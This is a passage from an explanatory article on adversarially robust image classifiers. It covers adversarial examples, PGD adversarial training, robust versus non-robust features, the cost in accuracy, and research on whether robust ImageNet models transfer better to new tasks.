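# Transfer-Learning and Interpretability Benefits of Adversarially Robust Representations

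## What is a robust representation, and why might it be a better one?

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network that keeps its answer when someone slightly alters the input image, even if they choose the most damaging small alteration. Standard classifiers have almost none of this robustness. Engineers make classifiers robust through adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst small perturbation of each image instead of the image itself. They first did this for security, in applications such as face recognition and self-driving cars. Robust networks classify unaltered images less accurately than standard networks of the same design. From about 2018, however, several researchers reported that the features inside robust networks were better in some ways, despite the networks' lower accuracy.

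### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a test image plus a perturbation that is too small to see but changes the network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a perturbed copy that looks the same to people but gets a different label. An attacker computes the perturbation for that specific image, usually from the network's gradients, rather than adding random noise.

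The 2013 work also found that perturbations computed for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images. A quirk in one network's weights would not carry over to others, so the cause is probably something the networks share. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that such results suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores have still not learned the concepts that make a label correct.

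### Training against the worst case

Write θ for the weights of a classifier and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on an image x with label y, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Standard training seeks the weights with the lowest average loss over the data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Nothing in this formula concerns the images that lie close to x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the objective:

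$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size of δ that the network must withstand. The inner maximisation is the attack on one image, and the outer minimisation is the training.

The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image has three brightness values per pixel, each normally between 0 and 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all of them change at once, each by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so larger changes to some values leave less room for changes to others. A typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a change of about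 two levels in 255 to every value, or a change from black to white in three pixels.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which works as follows in the ℓ∞ case.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which the loss rises.
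3. Move each value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region, by clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from step 2. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of two levels each with a budget of eight.

The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed image with its original label. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst case is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and the attack finds only approximate maxima, so the case for the method is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with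 no outliers. A much stronger gradient-based attack therefore seems unlikely, at least for those networks. They also found that small networks failed to learn under this training and ended up predicting one class for every image.

### Useful features that people cannot see

The penultimate layer of a deep classifier turns the image x into a vector of activations, R(x), called the representation. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the entries of that vector. In a ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network used in much of this literature, R(x) has 2,048 entries. A robust representation is the R(x) of an adversarially trained network.

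Ideally, R(x) would record features a person might mention, such as fur or wheels, though not necessarily one per entry, since a network may represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that standard networks fall well short of this ideal. They adjusted an image until its representation nearly matched that of an unrelated image, yet to a person it still looked like the original. So two images can have similar representations in a standard network without looking alike to people.

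What, then, does a standard network respond to? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer with exact definitions. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

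$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Standard training selects features only for their correlation with the label, so it favours a faint pixel pattern over a visible ear whenever the pattern predicts better. On this account, an adversarial perturbation flips patterns that actually predict the class. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network can also fool another.

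Ilyas and colleagues tested the account by building new training sets. They made the "robust dataset" using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, changed it by gradient descent until its representation in the robust network matched that of x, and gave it x's label. The new image should carry the features the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random image has no systematic relation to the label. They made a "non-robust dataset" the same way from a standard network. They then trained new networks on each set by standard training and tested them on the original test images.

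| Training set and method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2, ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The third row is surprising because the network withstood about half of the attacks even though its training included no attacks. Adversarial training did much better, at 82%, so the data account for only some of the robustness. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, which suggests that the images were not merely a way of copying the old network's weights.

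In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to some other class t, and then relabelled it as t. To a person, the resulting training images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog with the label "cat". Networks trained on them still classified correctly labelled, unaltered test images far above chance. When t was chosen at random, they scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. However, the perturbations may leak a little robust information about t, and Gabriel Goh showed that such leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment ruled out this explanation by always making t the next class in the list, so that relying on visible features would give wrong answers. The networks still reached 43.7% and 64.4%, and only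 patterns that people do not see could have produced those scores.

Adversarial examples need not exploit useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network can learn nothing general, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that a pattern can help a classifier trained on labels but be useless under other training methods. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the same recipe and trained networks on them in four ways: with labels, and without labels by contrastive learning (matching altered copies of one image), filling in masked patches, or removing noise. For each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the method achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79.1% of the original accuracy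 in the worst of the four cases, while non-robust features kept 30.7%.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the two kinds of feature are equally real, and it suggests that robust features are more general-purpose. But both datasets came from networks trained with labels, so the test does not rule out that the other methods find useful non-robust patterns of their own. Li and colleagues also reported that networks trained on the robust dataset did poorly against stronger ℓ∞ attacks. Whether a feature counts as robust is therefore best understood as depending on the norm, the perturbation budget and the attack.

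### The price in accuracy

If non-robust features help to predict labels, a network that can't use them should make more mistakes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial problem. One feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95. Each of d other features is noise plus a tiny shift η towards the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1. The paper proves that any classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature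 has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Real networks behave at least roughly like this. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, standard accuracy fell from 92.20% without adversarial training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% as the ℓ∞ budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With very little training data the effect can reverse, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training raised accuracy. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, Engstrom and colleagues reported that a standard ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.13% under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 3. The robust ResNet-50 classified 35.16% correctly under the same attack and 57.90% of unaltered images, a large loss of about 18 points on the latter.

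Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. The artificial problem is constructed so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that such a classifier should be possible for photographs, because near-identical images from different classes are so rare that the standard test sets contain none. It attributes the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Those methods have since improved. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and finds accuracies of 50 to 84% on unaltered images and 26 to 64% under attack. One of them, built on a large Swin transformer, reaches 78.80% and 62.12%, which makes it more accurate on unaltered images than the standard ResNet-50 of 2019. However, robust models are still substantially less accurate than standard models of the same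 or similar architecture.

### Robustness as a prior on features

An adversarially robust network is less accurate than a standard one, but its features may still be more useful. Engstrom and colleagues suggested treating adversarial training as a prior, a built-in preference for some features over others. Convolutional layers similarly build in the assumption that an object remains the same when it shifts across the picture, which improves image networks. Adversarial training builds in the assumption that tiny changes to pixels do not matter. People ignore such changes, so a network trained to ignore them shares more of its invariances with human vision. They hypothesized that this would push the network towards the features people use.

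The last step of this argument is weak, because a feature can be robust without being one that people use. Average brightness over the left third of a picture resists small perturbations very well, but people don't use it to recognise a dog. If it happened to correlate with a label, a network could still rely on it after adversarial training. People also ignore changes of lighting and viewpoint that lie far outside any small ε-ball. Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of two Gaussian clouds of data supports the same doubt. As ε grows, the robust classifier's measure of distance becomes a blend of the one natural to the data and the plain ℓ2 norm. In that model at least, the training enforces a preference for ℓ2 geometry. Only experiments can settle whether this preference also leads to human features, let alone to natural abstractions (summaries of the world on which many different learners would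 converge). Researchers have claimed four benefits for robust representations: that they transfer better to new tasks, that their individual units are easier to visualise and understand, that they yield more faithful attributions, and that they make concepts in images easier to edit.

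## Do adversarially trained ImageNet models transfer better to new tasks?

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task for a different task. Engineers rely on it when labelled images are scarce. Oxford 102 Flowers, a common benchmark, has only 2,040 training images for 102 kinds of flower, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million images. Most people therefore start from a network already trained on ImageNet. The first claimed benefit of robust representations is that an adversarially trained network is a better starting point than a standard one, even though it is less accurate on ImageNet.

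### Two ways to reuse a network

In fixed-feature transfer, the engineer freezes the pre-trained weights θ₀, computes the representation R(x) of each new image, and trains only a linear classifier on top. With ℓ for the loss computed from the class scores, the problem is:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\sum_i \ell\big(W R_{\theta_0}(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)$$

For a ResNet-50 and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, W and b have 20,490 parameters in total. Full-network transfer minimises the same loss over θ as well, starting from θ₀, so it trains more than 20 million parameters.

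Fixed-feature transfer tests a representation more directly than full-network transfer, because a linear classifier can only use information that is linearly decodable from R(x). Full-network transfer changes the features, so a good result may only mean that θ₀ was a good starting point. It is usually more accurate, though. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that it outperformed fixed-feature transfer in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

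### Why people expected robust models to transfer badly

Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings and transferred each to 12 other datasets. They measured accuracy p on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), because a gain of one percentage point is a bigger improvement when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles them. On this scale, ImageNet accuracy correlated almost perfectly with average accuracy on the new tasks (r = 0.99 for fixed-feature transfer and 0.96 for full-network transfer). If the same relationship held for robust models, a robust ResNet-50 with 57.90% accuracy on ImageNet would transfer much worse than a standard one with 76.13%.

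However, the rule came from 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, so applying it to a network at 58% meant extrapolating a long way. It also depended on the networks' shared training settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks instead, the fixed-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout (switching off random activations during training). These choices moved ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed fixed-feature transfer about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. So two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their features are for other tasks.

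### Results on twelve classification datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two wider versions of ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4. They trained each in the standard way and also adversarially, with nine ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to eleven of the 12 datasets used by Kornblith and colleagues, and to Caltech-256 in place of PASCAL VOC 2007.

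For each dataset and each type of transfer, they searched for the best architecture, training settings and, for robust models, budget. They then averaged accuracy over ten trials and used Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variance in the two groups, to compare the averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the robust model's lead in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fixed-feature: robust | Standard | Lead | Full-network: robust | Standard | Lead |
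|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.24 | 38.52 | 5.72 | 86.26 | 86.19 | 0.07 |
| Birdsnap | 50.75 | 48.40 | 2.35 | 76.41 | 75.90 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 81.29 | 14.21 | 98.70 | 97.72 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16 | 60.08 | 21.08 | 89.22 | 86.20 | 3.02 |
| Caltech-101 | 92.54 | 90.01 | 2.53 | 95.67 | 94.85 | 0.82 |
| Caltech-256 | 85.16 | 82.87 | 2.29 | 87.92 | 86.54 | 1.38 |
| Cars | 51.35 | 44.54 | 6.81 | 91.37 | 91.37 | 0.00 |
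| DTD (textures) | 70.38 | 70.32 | 0.06 | 77.05 | 76.11 | 0.94 |
| Flowers | 92.05 | 91.83 | 0.22 | 96.94 | 97.13 | −0.19 |
| Food | 69.32 | 65.73 | 3.59 | 89.10 | 88.61 | 0.49 |
| Pets | 92.08 | 91.92 | 0.16 | 94.36 | 94.43 | −0.07 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.80 | 56.02 | 2.78 | 64.97 | 63.90 | 1.07 |

In fixed-feature transfer, the robust model had the higher average on all twelve datasets, though by less than a quarter of a point on three of them. In full-network transfer, it was significantly better on eight, and the test was inconclusive on the other four (Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets). The expectation that robust models would transfer worse was therefore wrong, at least for the best robust model on each dataset.

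Robust models with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues trained six more architectures with the same perturbation budget, ε = 3, and transferred them to CIFAR-10 by full-network transfer. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in transfer accuracy, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. They concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other is held fixed.

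### How large is the advantage?

The fixed-feature leads average 5.15 points across the twelve datasets. The two CIFAR datasets account for 57% of the total, and the average over the other ten is 2.65 points. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and this low resolution probably explains much of the large gains. The full-network leads average 0.75 points, or 0.50 without the CIFAR datasets.

Average gains in percentage points understate some of the improvements where accuracy is already high. On CIFAR-10, full-network transfer from a robust model cut the error rate from 2.28% to 1.30%, a 43% reduction. The reduction was 22% on CIFAR-100 but only 2 to 3% on SUN397 and Birdsnap, so robust pre-training typically helps only a little when engineers can retrain the whole network.

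The models tie on Cars and Aircraft because the starting weights hardly matter on these datasets, so better ones can't help much. Kornblith and colleagues had found that ImageNet pre-training of any kind barely helps on either dataset. Their best network reached 93.3% on Cars with pre-training and 92.7% without it, and 89.0% and 88.8% on Aircraft. In fixed-feature transfer, where the pre-trained features stay unchanged, the robust models led by 6.81 points on Cars and 5.72 on Aircraft.

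### Many robust models against a few standard ones

For each dataset, Salman and colleagues could choose from 36 robust networks (four architectures times nine budgets) but only four standard ones. The larger selection favours the robust networks even if robustness has no effect. Suppose all 40 networks were equally good and luck alone spread their results with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 36 would then beat the best of four by about a third of a point on average, which is nearly half of the full-network advantage.

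Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another, so a lucky result in the first round should fall back in the second. The conference version of the paper lacked this safeguard. It reported the best averages over three trials, which give mean leads of 5.06 points for fixed-feature transfer and 0.82 for full-network transfer. With fresh seeds, the leads are 5.15 and 0.75. Luck in the transfer training therefore contributed very little to the overall result, although it could decide close comparisons. On Flowers, the robust model led by 0.17 points in full-network transfer before the change and trailed by 0.19 after it.

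New seeds do not remove luck in the ImageNet training, because both rounds apparently used the same pre-trained networks, and a network with unusually good or bad features would keep them in both. The standard WRN-50-4 may have unusually bad features. It scored 79.81% in fixed-feature transfer to CIFAR-10, while the WRN-50-4 trained with ε = 0.01 scored 89.90%, even though their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same (77.91% and 78.02%). A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. In the other three architectures, training with the same ε changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.5 points.

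Robustness is unlikely to cause a ten-point jump at such a budget. Salman and colleagues interpret the results as showing that width helps only robust models, but an unnoticed fault in training one standard network would produce much the same pattern. Which explanation is right matters because, in their detailed tables, a WRN-50-4 was the best robust model for fixed-feature transfer on all 12 datasets. Without that architecture, the best robust model's average lead over the best standard model falls from 5.06 to 3.51 points. On the ten datasets other than CIFAR, the lead falls from 2.55 to 0.78 points, and the standard model does better on Flowers and SUN397.

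The CIFAR gains do not depend on a single network, since the best robust version of each architecture beat its standard counterpart by 14 to 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 to 23 on CIFAR-100. The evidence for a large fixed-feature advantage is strong on the CIFAR datasets and fairly weak elsewhere. Training several standard networks of each architecture from different seeds would show how much of the remaining advantage is real.

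### Detecting and outlining objects

Salman and colleagues also tried two tasks that require locating objects. In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and names it. In instance segmentation, it also marks which pixels belong to the object. The usual measure for both is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. They started the main part of each system from a pre-trained ResNet-50, then trained the system on the new task. Their results are below, with standard deviations over four runs where they gave them.

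| Task and measure | Standard start | Best robust start |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC detection, box AP | 52.80 | 53.87 |
| COCO detection, box AP | 39.80 ± 0.08 | 40.07 ± 0.10 |
| COCO segmentation, box AP | 40.67 ± 0.06 | 40.91 ± 0.15 |
| COCO segmentation, mask AP | 36.92 ± 0.08 | 37.08 ± 0.10 |

Robustly pre-trained networks scored higher on every task, but their margins on COCO, the larger dataset, are below 0.3 points. The margin on PASCAL VOC is about one point, but it compares the best of twelve robust networks with a single standard one. The results also depend on which standard network is used. The detection software came with settings tuned for a slightly different version of ResNet-50. When Salman and colleagues compared their best robust networks with that version, the standard network was ahead by 0.07 points on COCO detection, though still behind on the other tasks. These results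 suggest that robust pre-training does no harm in detection and segmentation, and may help a little.

### Small datasets and short training

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, but varied the amount of training data. They retrained the last layer of one standard and three robust ResNet-50s, along with zero, one, three or nine of the preceding blocks of layers. This lies between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained 14,400 networks in total, including repeats.

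Retraining three blocks of the robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 3 worked best overall. Each pair in the table gives the standard network's accuracy first, then this robust network's. The last column is the robust network's average lead across all six datasets.

| Training images | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | KMNIST | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.97 / 8.54 | 23.50 / 37.90 | 34.29 / 51.76 | 9.4 |
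| 400 | 18.57 / 21.74 | 37.30 / 61.97 | 52.45 / 71.65 | 10.2 |
| 3,200 | 51.46 / 56.91 | 74.31 / 85.55 | 81.42 / 89.68 | 5.3 |
| 25,600 | 75.08 / 75.68 | 92.24 / 94.36 | 97.01 / 97.52 | 0.7 |
| Full training set | 78.49 / 79.24 | 95.33 / 96.02 | 98.07 / 98.35 | 0.4 |

The robust network's advantage is large when the new task has little training data. On SVHN, it scored higher with 1,600 images (77.84%) than the standard network did with 3,200. With the full training sets of 50,000 images or more, the lead almost disappears, and a network trained from scratch beat both pre-trained networks on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST. Kornblith and colleagues had found that the benefit of ImageNet pre-training in general also shrinks as training data increases.

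The robust network also learned faster. With 3,200 training images, it was ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 passes through the data. Retraining takes the same amount of compute for both kinds of network, but the original adversarial training used 20 attack steps per update, so it took roughly twenty times as much compute as standard training. An engineer who downloads a robust network skips this step.

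Two features of the design may exaggerate these gains. All six datasets consist of small images that Utrera and colleagues had to enlarge, and Salman and colleagues saw their largest gains on such datasets. Utrera and colleagues also used a single learning rate, 0.1, for every network. If that rate suited the robust networks better, tuning the rate separately for each network would shrink their lead.

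In an early experiment, Shafahi and colleagues found that a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations did worse than a standard one after transfer to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues pointed out that their best network used an ℓ2 budget. The difference in norm can't fully explain the conflict, because their network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 also beat the standard one on both datasets at every training-set size. Differences in the retraining procedure may account for it, but neither team tested this.

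### Which training images shape a prediction?

Utrera and colleagues wanted to know whether the robust network learned a new task in a more human way. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the estimate is:

$$-\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{\text{test}}, y_{\text{test}})$$

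They retrained both networks on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and found the most influential training image for each test image. That image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. At least three of the five most influential images shared the test image's label in 77.3% of cases for the robust network and 53.8% for the standard one. The robust network was only about four percentage points more accurate, so accuracy alone probably does not explain the difference.

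Utrera and colleagues concluded that robust representations contain more information that people would recognise, and that the network learns from similar-looking examples as people do. The label counts show only that the robust network groups images by class more tightly, which it could do using features that mean nothing to a person. The evidence for visual similarity comes from ten test images, one per class. The robust network's most influential image often looks more like the test image than the standard network's does. For a blue car, for instance, the robust network's top image was another blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck. The researchers did not ask people to rate the similarity across a larger sample.

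Better transfer may not require adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with random Gaussian noise, limited to the same ℓ2 size of 3. It transferred better than the standard network, and its ImageNet accuracy of 74.02% was only about two points lower. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations transferred better again, even when the attack took just one step. However, Utrera and colleagues trained the noise network themselves and downloaded the standard one, so differences in training settings could also have contributed to the noise network's better transfer.

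## When does the transfer advantage appear or vanish, and what explains it?

Whether a robust network transfers better than a standard one depends mostly on the perturbation budget and the resolution of the new images. A large budget greatly improves transfer to small or blurry images but usually worsens transfer to sharp ones.

### The best budget depends on the dataset

Salman and colleagues reported that the best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for the other ten datasets. The CIFAR-100 figure matches their full-network transfer results, but in fixed-feature transfer all four architectures did best on that dataset with a budget of 3. For a ResNet-50 in fixed-feature transfer, the best budget on the other ten datasets ranged from 1 on Aircraft to 0 on Flowers, where the standard network did slightly better than the robust ones.

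They explain the pattern with a set of images that are black except for one pixel value, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard network can separate the classes however small δ is. When δ = 1, the full range from black to white, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can erase the difference using a third of the budget, so adversarial training with ε = 3 teaches a network to ignore it. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the value by only a tenth of that range, so a network trained with ε = 0.1 can still use the difference.

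Enlarging a small image makes such details bigger. Salman and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images from 32 to 256 pixels on each side before cropping them, so each original pixel became a block of 8 by 8. If all 64 values in the block differ by 1, the ℓ2 distance between the classes is √64 = 8, well above the budget of 3, though smooth interpolation makes the distance somewhat smaller. A network trained with ε = 3 can therefore use details of an enlarged CIFAR image that would be too fine for it in a sharp photograph.

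They tested this idea by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging them again and repeating the transfer experiments. The table gives fixed-feature accuracy (%) on some of the datasets for a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one (ε = 3).

| Dataset | Original images: standard | Original images: robust | Shrunk images: standard | Shrunk images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
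| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 79.63 | 94.81 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.32 | 15.87 | 28.59 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 87.43 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.83 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69 | 49.30 | 23.62 | 33.90 |

On the ten datasets other than CIFAR, the robust network went from 5.5 points behind on average to 12.2 points ahead. The photographs and classes were the same, so the loss of detail alone reversed the result. A budget of 3 now worked best on nine of the 12 datasets.

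Shrinking the images hurt both networks, but the standard one lost much more, dropping 37 points on Pets while the robust one dropped 13. The robust network probably relies on coarse patterns that survive shrinking, while the standard network also relies on fine detail that is lost. Salman and colleagues called resolution a crude stand-in for how fine the useful features are, and asked for further tests. Still, this is the most informative experiment on the subject because the advantage appears when only the resolution changes. The effect is much weaker when the whole network is retrained on shrunk images, where the robust ResNet-50 led by only 1.3 points on average across the same ten datasets.

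### Accuracy, width and texture

ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network transfer better among the six networks trained with ε = 3 than among their standard counterparts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, barely, Caltech-256. On Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets, it explained less of the variance for the robust networks than for the standard ones (72% against 87% on Pets). With only six networks per group, one outlier can change these figures a lot.

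The same experiment gives clearer evidence about when robustness helps transfer. The networks with ε = 3 were 11 to 21 points less accurate on ImageNet than their standard counterparts, yet they transferred better in all 12 comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets. On the other five datasets, they transferred worse in 29 of 30 comparisons. Robustness at this level can outweigh a large loss of ImageNet accuracy, but apparently only when the new images are small.

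Salman and colleagues also found that each time they doubled the width of a robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3), its fixed-feature accuracy rose on all 12 datasets. As standard networks got wider, their accuracy levelled off or fell, which is consistent with earlier work that found extra width hurts transfer.

The evidence that width improves transfer is convincing for robust networks, but the contrary result for standard networks depends on the standard WRN-50-4 alone, whose features may be unusually bad. Doubling the width of the standard ResNet-50 improved transfer on 11 of the 12 datasets, and accuracy fell only at the next doubling, to the WRN-50-4. When Salman and colleagues trained both wide architectures with an almost negligible perturbation budget of 0.01, the wider one did better on every dataset. Width may therefore well help standard networks too.

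Width should also help robust networks more than standard ones because adversarial training requires more capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks failed to learn when trained this way. From the ResNet-50 to the wider WRN-50-4, ImageNet accuracy rose by 6.8 points with adversarial training at ε = 3 and by 2.1 points with standard training. If accuracy helps transfer at a fixed budget, the accuracy gain alone should make wider robust networks transfer better.

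Adversarial training may encourage networks to ignore texture, but that alone does not seem to explain why robust networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues compared them with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces the original textures with those of paintings, so networks must rely more on shape. The robust networks transferred better on every dataset in the comparison. However, the stylised images also look less like the photographs in the new tasks, which may have made the networks trained on them transfer less well.

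### Why a little robustness often works best

On sharp photographs, the best perturbation budgets (ε) are small, partly because they reduce accuracy only slightly. The ImageNet accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 75.80% to 74.78% with ε = 0.1, but to 62.83% with ε = 3. If accuracy and robustness both help transfer, the best tradeoff on fine-grained tasks should be at a small ε.

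A small budget can also change the features considerably. In a separate experiment, an ℓ∞ budget of half a brightness level per input value raised a ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.16% to 90.55%. Changing all 150,528 values by half a level gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 0.76, and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1 gave similar accuracies of 91.10% and 92.86%. The choice of norm therefore seems to matter less than the overall size of the perturbation.

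Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, proposed that slightly robust networks share features with a wide range of other networks. They tested this with targeted attacks, which change an image until a network assigns it to a chosen wrong class. If a second network assigns the changed image to the same class, the two networks probably use similar patterns in similar ways. They generated these images using ResNet-50s trained with different budgets, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and then tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of images that the second network assigned to the chosen class.

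| Budget of the ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

VGG16 is a convolutional network, while ViT is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP learned to match images with captions rather than with ImageNet labels. For the convolutional networks in the study, attack success peaked at a budget of about 0.1. Springer and colleagues suggest that networks trained with larger budgets ignore many of the non-robust features that standard networks use, so attacks made with them don't alter those features. A slightly robust network would use both robust features and some non-robust ones.

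They offer this overlap as a reason why slightly robust networks transfer better. The overlap with CLIP, which was trained on a different task, supports this explanation. But the experiments measured how often attacks succeeded, not accuracy on new tasks, and a feature that many networks use may still be useless for telling aircraft apart.

The advantage is also small. In fixed-feature transfer on the ten datasets other than CIFAR, robust ResNet-50s beat the standard one by an average of only 1.4 points, even with the best of nine budgets chosen for each dataset.

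### Does robust training preserve information for distant tasks?

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, explain the gain through information theory. They start from how strongly the representation z responds to a small change in the image x. They describe this with a sensitivity matrix S, which has large eigenvalues in the directions where small changes to x affect z the most. Treating z as slightly noisy, they show that for a small perturbation of size ε,

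$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

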